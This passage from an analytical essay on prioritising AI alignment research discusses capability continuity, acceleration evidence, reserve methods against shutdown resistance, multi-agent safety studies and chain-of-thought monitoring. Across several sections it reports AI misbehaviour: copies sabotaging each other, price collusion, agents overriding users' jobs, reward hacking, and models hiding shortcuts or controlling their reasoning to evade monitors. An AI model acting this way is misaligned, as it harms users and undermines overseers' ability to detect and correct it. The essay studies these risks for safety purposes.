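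For AI, this creates what Shah and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Researchers who prepare before the evidence is clear may study measures that turn out to be unworkable or unnecessary, but waiting for conclusive evidence is too dangerous. The compromise is to work now on risks from foreseeable abilities and defer those that would need abilities no one can yet foresee. Deferring helps because precautions are much easier to design once people know how an ability will arise, and some of the worries may turn out to be unfounded.

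Shah and colleagues are now working on AI agents, on AI that does research much as people do, and on systems that develop concepts their overseers don't easily understand. They defer the risk that an AI will edit its own weights, along with most problems of superintelligence. They also defer goal drift, in which a model forms new concepts by reasoning during use and comes to understand its goals differently, so its earlier alignment training no longer holds. They judged that models were not good enough at learning during use for this to happen, and advised researchers to keep measuring that ability.

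Deferring work on goal drift is reasonable if developers follow the advice to keep measuring it, because the measurements would show when to stop waiting. The judgement that this work can wait dates from 2025, so developers need to repeat it for each new generation of models. There is no such obvious sign of when to start work on aligning superintelligence. Shah and colleagues expect that automated researchers will replace human ones before superintelligence arrives, and that AI systems people have already aligned will help to align their successors.

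They prefer "anytime" measures to keep lead times short, since they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They accept that these measures are imperfect and that some theoretical approaches might give stronger guarantees if they were ready in time. They still recommend some long-term bets, including the theory of agents, the science of deep learning and formal methods, because this work takes so long that it would be too late to start after a warning.

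### Approximate continuity

Deferring a risk is safe only if people will see it coming. Shah and colleagues therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as computation, data and research effort grow. They make no assumption about how fast this growth will be in calendar time. They can tolerate sudden improvements that are rare, not too large, and limited to a narrow skill, because the model's other weaknesses will still hold it back.

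A search for past discontinuities in other technologies found several cases in which a measure of progress jumped by more than a century's worth of earlier improvement, but also found that such jumps are rare. Shah and colleagues argue that when thousands of people work on a problem, progress is the sum of many small contributions, so one breakthrough seldom changes the total much.

Evidence on how well AI capabilities can be predicted is mixed. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Another found that when training computation grew tenfold, predictions of scores on broad benchmarks were off by up to 20 points, which could easily matter for safety. On individual tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to more than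 90% accuracy in one step. One was GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems, where the step increased training computation more than tenfold.

Shah and colleagues admit that a large enough change of paradigm could break the pattern. They also quote a 1959 argument against expecting much warning, in which the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that no "mechanical brain" would be very useful until it was close to the size at which it could design better machines. If so, there would be very little time between having no good machine and having many excellent ones. Good was wrong about usefulness, since language models became useful well before they could do much research.

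Smooth growth in ability also doesn't guarantee smooth changes in behaviour. A model might become steadily better at predicting its overseers and start to deceive them only when deception is likely to succeed. Its benchmark scores would show nothing unusual at that point.

### The sharp left turn

In July 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an AI's capabilities will probably generalise further than its alignment. He expects that at some point an AI will become good enough at reasoning to master many fields it was not trained in, and that its alignment training won't extend to the new situations. He called this the "sharp left turn".

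Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, and it produced brains that could later build rockets, which no ancestor had needed. But people did not end up with the goal of having as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception. He thinks failed predictions correct a mind that reasons badly, but nothing comparable corrects a mind that has learned slightly wrong goals.

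If Soares is right, the warning may come too late to act on, which favours methods that are ready beforehand. But he expects methods that researchers have tested only on weaker systems to fail. Starting early on chain-of-thought reading would therefore do little to prepare for a sharp left turn, and someone with his view has more reason to work on theory, or on stopping AI development before the turn.

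*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that a sudden change could be fatal even if alignment is fairly easy. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. Cugnot left out brakes because stationary engines had never needed them, and he is said to have driven into a wall. In the essay's scenario, developers align a model that is just short of dangerous and then scale it up. Their methods fail on the new model. A little tinkering could have fixed the methods, but the model gets past the developers' tests and they lose control before they can try.

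Readers of the essay objected that AI development is more continuous than this. They argued that if current approaches work, a superintelligence will have an architecture like its predecessor's, only larger, and developers will have trained many smaller versions first. One reader accepted that a new kind of failure could appear at any step, but saw no reason to think one likely at the last step if none had appeared in the several steps before it.

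That reply is persuasive for failures that depend on size, but weaker for those that depend on opportunity, as Cugnot's did. His engine may have been only a modest improvement on earlier ones, but it was the first that could crash into a wall. Likewise, a model slightly more capable than the last might be the first that could escape its overseers, and so the first for which trying would make sense.

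### Which methods need gradual progress?

Dung and Mai treat extreme capability and sudden jumps as one failure mode, but they separate the two when discussing each technique. A very capable system can defeat some methods even if it is developed slowly. Other methods could work at high levels of capability, but only if capability increases in small steps.

| Technique | Needs gradual progress? | Reason |
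|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Yes | Each generation supervises the next, so a large gap leaves a supervisor that is too weak |
| Learning from AI feedback | Probably | As far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has shown it working with a much weaker evaluator |
| Learning from human feedback | Not especially | It fails when people can no longer judge the outputs, at whatever speed that point arrives |
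| Debate | Not especially | The judge may be unable to follow a debate between far more capable systems |
| Representation engineering | No | It acts on the model's internal activations, without a weaker supervisor |
| Iterated amplification | No | A person decides how to divide the tasks and so controls which skills the system learns |

Weak-to-strong generalisation depends on small steps in capability. For example, if a supervisor can reliably train a model at most twice as capable as itself, developers could reach a system eight times as capable in three steps, with each new model supervising the next. If capability rose eightfold in one step, no existing model would be capable enough to supervise the new one.

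Dung and Mai may overrate representation engineering. Researchers have to refit the tool to each new model and check that it still finds the right concepts, and a sudden jump in capabilities leaves them little time to do either. Behavioural tests also need gradual progress, because testers learn from each model what to look for in the next.

### How fast is AI progressing?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pre-training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies use this measure to set shared safety standards. It is

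log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next),

so a lower figure is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

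There are several reasons not to read this as a sevenfold acceleration in AI. The measure covers only pre-training, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's curve in response. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. The test text was also a small sample of OpenAI's own code.

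The recent fast progress may even be a result of the slow period before it. gw (2026) argues in a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate of progress is partly catch-up and would not continue.

Broader measures show a smaller acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

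nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that still receives new posts, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case there is less reason to expect the speed to keep doubling.

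But AI now does a good deal of research work. OpenAI published figures on its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

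### Why faster progress is not the same as a jump

Suppose ten generations of models separate today's systems from the first dangerous one, and a new generation appears every four months. Developers have 40 months and ten chances to test their methods. If progress is twice as fast, they have 20 months but still ten chances. If development instead jumps from the third generation to the tenth, they miss six generations that might have revealed a problem.

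So far the evidence points to acceleration without large jumps. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the highest score on this index rose from 144.6 to 158.6 in eight steps, the largest being 2.8 points. Even the arrival of reasoning models looked more like a speedup than a jump. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around that time on three of four measures. It found no speedup on the fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no external tools. These figures mostly cover the period before the latest acceleration, so they can't rule out larger steps since then.

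Faster AI progress still shortens the warning. In the earlier example, a warning could come at any time in the last 24 months. If AI progress doubles in speed, that period shrinks to 12 months, and the longest lead time that makes waiting worthwhile falls from 8.4 months to 4.2. A method with a six-month lead time, which could safely wait at the original speed, then has only a 50% chance of being ready.

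The speed could also keep rising. Shah and colleagues describe a standard economic model of what happens once AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If A is the efficiency of AI software and c is the amount of computation,

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β),

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, progress slows down. An estimate for computer chess put λ/β at 0.83. Estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, but the data were too poor to be sure.

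Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns against confusing early full automation of AI research with an accelerating feedback loop afterwards. He thinks the findings on Anthropic are strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, and moderate evidence for the loop. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If that is even roughly right, work on methods that take more than a few months to develop can't be postponed.

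Shah and colleagues would count even this as continuous, because automated research is one of the inputs. Their assumption is therefore easier to satisfy than it sounds, and less reassuring for people whose own work doesn't speed up.

The signs may also become harder to read. In the full title of their METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. So a company may get a timely warning that independent researchers and funders don't see.

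### Will AI researchers make late work cheap?

Waiting would be much safer if AI could build an alignment method in weeks once people knew which one they needed. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He focuses on an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he borrows from Jan Leike for AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

Carlsmith argues that this is a better target than aligning a superintelligence directly. It can't be harder, because a team that could align a superintelligence could also align a weaker system that does research. He also expects that any AI capable of taking control from people would be capable of expert alignment research, so somebody will probably have a suitable system for at least a while before it is too late. What matters is whether people can get good research out of it. He lists several ways in which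 this could fail:

- People can't judge the research well enough, so the AI learns to cheat or they have no idea what to make of its results.
- The AI is scheming for power, and sabotages its research or holds back its best work.
- There are too few examples of good alignment research and too few experts to give feedback.
- Nobody puts in the dull, task-specific effort that automation usually needs.
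- The AI does good research, but companies give it too little time, computing power or staff.
- No amount of research at the level of human experts is enough to solve the problem.

Late work on a specific system is somewhat easier to judge, because AI researchers can test their ideas on a system that exists. But it can still be hard to tell whether an AI is honestly trying to do good work. People can often tell this about a human colleague, and Carlsmith notes that similar evidence about an AI is harder to get.

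However, a change of paradigm would worsen the shortage of examples. Alignment is already a young field, and AI researchers would have almost no good research on the new kind of system to learn from.

The slowest human step also limits how much time automation can save. Suppose a method takes twelve months, and AI can do 80% of the work ten times as fast while people do the rest at their usual speed. The lead time becomes

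12 × (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.4 months,

which is just short enough to wait for in the fast scenario above. If people have to do 40% of the work, it becomes 5.5 months, which is too long. Even infinitely fast AI would not help enough in that case, because the human part alone would take 4.8 months.

Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety research and capabilities research at similar rates for now, since both need people to write code, build datasets and run experiments. They also point out that safeguards that only stop a misaligned AI from doing serious harm won't make it try its best to align its successor.

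*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that the plan uses untested methods on a problem of unknown difficulty, and that the more work people hand over, the harder it is for them to tell whether that work is going well. One reader answered that most people who work on alignment already consider the plan unacceptably risky, but that this risk doesn't mean the plan will probably fail.

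Relying on automation therefore makes some work more urgent. People need ways to check research done by AI, and to detect sabotage in it, before they depend on it.

### Keeping methods in reserve

Developers can shorten a method's lead time by preparing the method and setting it aside. Dung and Mai suggest this for methods that developers might need if conditions change. For example, they think it is not yet clear whether or when current training will make resistance to shutdown a major problem. If it does, developers would benefit from being able to switch to a kind of training that makes resistance less likely.

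One candidate is the POST agent, proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It might prefer to earn more money before a shutdown on Friday, but it has no preference between a shutdown on Friday and one on Monday, so it gains nothing by paying to delay it.

A reserve can make a large difference when the warning is short. If the warning comes at some point in the last twelve months, a twelve-month method that nobody has started won't be ready in time. If researchers have already done eight months of the work, the method has a 67% chance of being ready.

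Keeping a method in reserve takes continued effort, because researchers have to repeat their tests as models change, and people who understand the method may move on to other work. Developers must also be willing to switch to it. A POST agent that works well in small experiments is of little use if, to adopt it, a company would have to retrain its best model, fall behind its competitors and decide for itself whether a few cases of resistance are serious enough to justify the change. Dung and Mai set the condition that the problem should be recognisable as a major one, but companies that gain from carrying on may take a long time to recognise it. A reserve method is more credible if developers agree beforehand which test result would make them use it.

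## Should methods assume one dominant AI or many?

Developers have to decide how many powerful AI systems an alignment method should cover. If one system is far stronger than all the others, its goals largely determine what happens, so a method that gives it good goals solves most of the problem. If many systems share power, they can cause harm as a group even when each one obeys its owner.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which three to eight AI sellers each tried to maximise their own profit. When the sellers could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Each seller did what its owner would have asked for, at the customers' expense.

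### Counting people and AI systems

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts alignment problems by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems receive it. An organisation counts as one person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. The paper lists 29 research directions, with more for the case of one person and one system than for any other combination.

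| People | AI systems | Everyday example | Research directions | One of the directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | A person with an AI assistant | 12 | Learning a person's preferences |
| One | Many | A company with a team of coding agents | 8 | Hierarchical learning with people in the loop |
| Many | One | Several governments that share a system | 5 | Shared control over whether the system runs |
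| Many | Many | Rival firms' trading programs on one exchange | 4 | Stable patterns of interaction that are compatible with human life |

Learning from human feedback, chain-of-thought reading and most interpretability tools belong in the first row. Developers can apply them to each AI in a group, but none of them checks what the AIs do together.

Critch and Krueger expect the situation in the first row to become the one in the last row fairly quickly, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. They argue that once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will try to reproduce it.

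Whether one developer dominates doesn't settle which row applies. A dominant developer might run thousands of copies of its best model, so it can still need methods for groups. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, disabled each other's accounts and wrote malicious code to kill each other's processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one copy had locked the others out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

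### What each route to a good outcome requires

Wei Dai (2019), in *AI Safety "Success Stories"*, approaches polarity from the other end, by asking how a line of safety research is supposed to lead to a good future. He compares five routes:

- **Sovereign Singleton.** An autonomous superintelligence takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
- **Pivotal Tool.** A limited AI performs one decisive act and then waits for instructions.
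- **Corrigible Contender.** An AI follows its users' current wishes and competes successfully with other AIs, some of which may be unaligned.
- **Interim Quality-of-Life Improver.** Governments restrict the most capable AI while safe, limited systems cure diseases and solve other problems.
- **Research Assistant.** A project with a small lead uses AI to speed up its research and increase the lead.

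| Route | Difficulty of the safety work | Reliance on people being safe | Lead over rivals | Tolerates a safety tax | Strong global coordination | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pivotal Tool | Medium | High | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrigible Contender | High | High | None | No | No | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
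| Research Assistant | Low | Medium | Low | Some | No | Yes |

The ratings are Dai's judgements, and readers disputed several of them, but they explain why researchers disagree about the safety tax. A singleton needs a large lead at the start, so its developers can give up some capability, and afterwards it has no competitors to fall behind. A contender has to keep up with its rivals indefinitely, so even a small tax can make the plan fail. A method with a high safety tax, such as iterated amplification, therefore suits a world with one clear leader, or one where governments restrain everybody, much better than an open contest.

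One reader thought the field was so young that most technical work could contribute to most of the routes. Another commenter partly agreed but pointed out that some research is aimed at a particular route. For example, work on safe question-answering AI mostly serves the Pivotal Tool route.

### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a model still behaves well when several copies of it work together for one client. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They used five Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

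In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be

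(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to trade lives against money, and teams often chose worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

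The models ranked differently on a second task, so the results don't show that more capable models generally make less safe teams. In this task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tests a team on one task learns little about how it will do on another.

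Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to fix the harm when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 0.039, so the behaviours account for

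(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84%

of the gap. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, since a Claude model labelled the behaviours and runs with more testing may have differed in other ways too. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the stronger models on the sepsis task. The best remedy was to have the manager write down what safety required of the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's files. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single agent's level with every model. On the news task, it did the same for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams stayed 8 points behind.

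The agents' individual training may be part of the cause. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned tasks, usually for good reason, because an agent that rewrites other people's work unasked can also be dangerous. But when agents work in a team, this restraint can leave nobody responsible for the team's overall result.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The nine agents in that study shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user and made the users share a scarce resource. Across 77 scenarios, they compared such a team with a single coordinator that served everyone, in effect comparing the last row of Critch and Krueger's division with the third.

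| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI use | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time to merge code before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

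These teams could exchange messages. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

The reasons varied. With the AI budget, a larger share of agents did nothing as the team grew. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. With the group bookings, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading the request.

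A group could score well even when agents treated some of its members badly. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so training agents on the group score alone might teach them to override people.

Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, but the remedies didn't work well in other settings. With the AI budget, adding an agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value lifted teams of four and eight above the coordinator. With group bookings, allowing only a lead agent to place the order barely helped. When Opus 5 teams that had failed were rerun, they honoured the request in 47.4% of reruns with a lead and 45.5% without one. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1%.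 At the clinic, firmer instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator, although the coordinator didn't get those instructions.

Most of these failures are more like poor coordination than bad intentions. A coordinator avoids many of them because it sees every request at once, but people with conflicting interests then have to agree on who controls it and trust it to treat them fairly, which rival companies or governments may refuse to do.

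### Which work should come first?

Many researchers would start with aligning a single system, because a dominant AI has to be aligned and so does each member of a group. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, accept this even though they argue for much more work on groups. The remedies above also depend on aligning individual systems, since a safety lead that doesn't care about patients won't help them.

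On this view, people can manage the rest by ordinary means. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Shah and colleagues add that techniques for aligning a model to any chosen target would give governments a tool for regulation.

The best reply is that making each agent safe, even if necessary, can still leave most of the danger in place. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system does. Many useful properties are not compositional. For example, ten agents that each spend less than $100 can together spend nearly $1,000. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites the more worrying result that a group of agents may not accept correction even when each of its members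 does.

A simple model shows when the order of work should change. Let p be the chance that one AI dominates, a the chance that individual systems are aligned, and g the chance that a group of aligned systems is safe. If misaligned systems always lead to disaster, the overall chance of a good outcome is

a × (p + (1 − p) × g).

Suppose the chance that one AI dominates (p) is 0.3, the chance that single-system alignment works (a) is 0.6, and the chance that group alignment works if there are many AIs (g) is 0.5. Raising a by one percentage point then adds 0.65 points to the overall chance of success, while raising g by one point adds only 0.42, so single-system work takes priority. If a is already 0.9 and g is 0.3, the gains are 0.51 and 0.63, so group work takes priority. Someone who thinks current alignment methods are going well therefore has more reason to work on groups, even though every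 scenario still needs single-system work.

The neglect of groups of AIs strengthens the case for studying them, because early work on a problem achieves more than later work. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current safety methods assume a single powerful system. They think general intelligence could first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another, with no single agent able to do everything. In August 2026 Anderson found almost no tests of groups of AIs in the reports that companies publish with new models.

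The gap may be closing. Earlier that month, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) set out a framework for the Australian government on agents that work across organisations.

Tomašev and colleagues propose methods that regulate how agents interact. An automatic circuit breaker would slow or stop trading between agents if activity suddenly surged. An agent would put down a deposit before a high-stakes task and lose it if its work was malicious or negligent. Agents that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a fee for making it less useful to others. They also suggest that a group of agents might be easier to govern than one powerful system, since overseers can watch transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning.

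A sceptic can answer that much of this work will happen anyway, because companies want their teams of agents to be useful, and a team that stalls or sabotages itself is a bad product. The fixes that have worked so far also take little effort, and many resemble ordinary management. They were specific to their settings, so research on today's teams may be of little use for later ones. Rules for a market could also fail against very capable misaligned agents, which might overwhelm or manipulate the people enforcing the rules.

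This answer is fairly convincing for a team with one owner, who bears the consequences of failure and can appoint a safety lead. It is much weaker when the agents belong to different people. In the 2010 "flash crash", which Critch and Krueger use as a warning, competing firms' trading programs together caused the stock market to plunge suddenly, and no firm had authority over the others' programs. Safety checks can also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful owners may lose business to careless ones. The case for separate work is therefore strongest in the last row of Critch and Krueger's division, where no single company has both the incentive and the power to fix the problem.

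### Dangerous abilities from parts that anyone can rebuild

Many safeguards also assume that only a few developers can produce dangerous AI. Those developers can then train their models to refuse harmful requests, restrict who uses them, watch for abuse and protect the weights from theft. Shah and colleagues rely on such measures against misuse, but acknowledge that the measures depend on dangerous abilities arising in centrally developed frontier models, and that this may not last.

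Their counterexample is an ability that comes from combining several components, each of them easy to reproduce. Tomašev and colleagues describe a harmless version, in which one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and assembles the results into a financial report. None of the four could write the report alone. If a similar combination could do something dangerous, a developer might add a safeguard to one component, but an attacker could rebuild that component without the safeguard.

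The danger can arise without an attacker. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group releases a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The first system finds the algorithm, adopts it and becomes impossible to stop. Neither group built the combined system, so neither would have tested it.

Controls on interactions would cover some of these cases, because they don't depend on who made each part. A marketplace could register every agent to a legal owner and look for clusters of agents that together solve problems none could solve alone. But somebody has to run the marketplace, and people who can rebuild all the parts can also connect them somewhere else. Methods for groups therefore reduce dependence on a few developers partly by shifting it to whoever controls the places where agents meet.

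## Can developers preserve the conditions that a method needs?

Developers' decisions help determine which scenario occurs, although the earlier calculations treat it as something developers can only forecast. A company that relies on reading its models' reasoning can refuse to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Using the method then requires keeping its assumptions true as well as doing the research.

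### What it is worth to make a scenario likelier

Take the break-even example again, with success rates of 60% for the specific method in its scenario, 5% for it elsewhere and 20% for the general method. If developers raise the scenario's probability from p₀ to p₁, the specific method's overall chance of success rises by

(p₁ − p₀) × (0.6 − 0.05).

Raising p from 40% to 60% therefore adds 11 percentage points. That is worth doing if the same money and loss of performance would add less than 11 points anywhere else.

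The same effort can achieve very little when p starts low. At 10%, the specific method has only a 10.5% chance of success, so developers would use the general one. Raising p to 30% increases the specific method's chance to 21.5%, 1.5 points better than the general method's. Raising p to only 25% gains them nothing, because the general method is still better.

Protecting a condition also requires some sacrifice with every new model, and several companies may have to make it. If five companies each independently have a 90% chance of keeping the condition, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one company gives it up, the other four can still monitor their own models, but not that company's.

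### Why written reasoning can reveal an intention

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a good test of whether developers can preserve the conditions a method needs, because it works on today's models and those conditions are already weakening. If an automated monitor flags something in a model's reasoning or actions, the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or ask a person to review it.

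A model's reasoning is informative partly because developers mostly reward a correct final answer and don't score the steps that led to it. Korbak and colleagues explain that the steps can therefore contain things that training would penalize in an answer, including an intention to misbehave. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues monitored a model's reasoning on programming tasks for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how developers score its work. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it watched, o3-mini, which is encouraging for anyone who expects to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor.

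Investigators also use models' reasoning after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models acted on their own initiative to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (*Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026) that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model writes its plans down. It may need the text as working memory on a hard task, or it may just tend to write plans down even when an easier task doesn't require it. The first reason protects people better, because training can change a tendency without changing the model's abilities. Nobody knows how much of the method's success so far depends on each.

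### A penalty on the reasoning

Google has published a measured example of the tendency changing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model.

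| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Terms related to shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was improving, but its solutions showed more cheating than before. If it had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that number had grown by the same 26%, the number it took silently would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

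In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model, and even at the end, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. But a single misdirected penalty probably made the reasoning less honest, though nobody at Google was trying to do that. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

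OpenAI has also graded written reasoning by accident. After investigating, it concluded that the training was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added, and hoped that a new detection system would prevent a repeat. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Anthropic may have made the same mistake. A company therefore needs both a policy against grading the reasoning and a way to notice when its training software does so anyway.

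Pressure can reach the reasoning even when no score depends on it directly. Korbak and colleagues describe several routes:

- The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may also change the reasoning.
- If human raters can see the reasoning, it may influence which answers they prefer.
- If developers use a monitor to find flaws in their training tasks and then fix them, the models that result from many rounds of this may be the ones whose reasoning the monitor didn't flag.

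The last route is awkward, because fixing flawed tasks is one of the best uses of a monitor.

Keeping the reasoning separate is also getting harder in ordinary use. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has tried to keep to a rule of not supervising models' reasoning. But models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so the separation between what they score and what they leave alone has become less clear.

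### Losing the condition through progress

Even if a company never grades its models' reasoning and never adopts a design that hides it, the models may still become harder to monitor, because a more capable model can do more before it needs to write anything down.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to be an example. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI measures this control by asking models to shape their reasoning in particular ways. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a more hopeful finding in *Reasoning models struggle to control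 their chains of thought, and that's good*.

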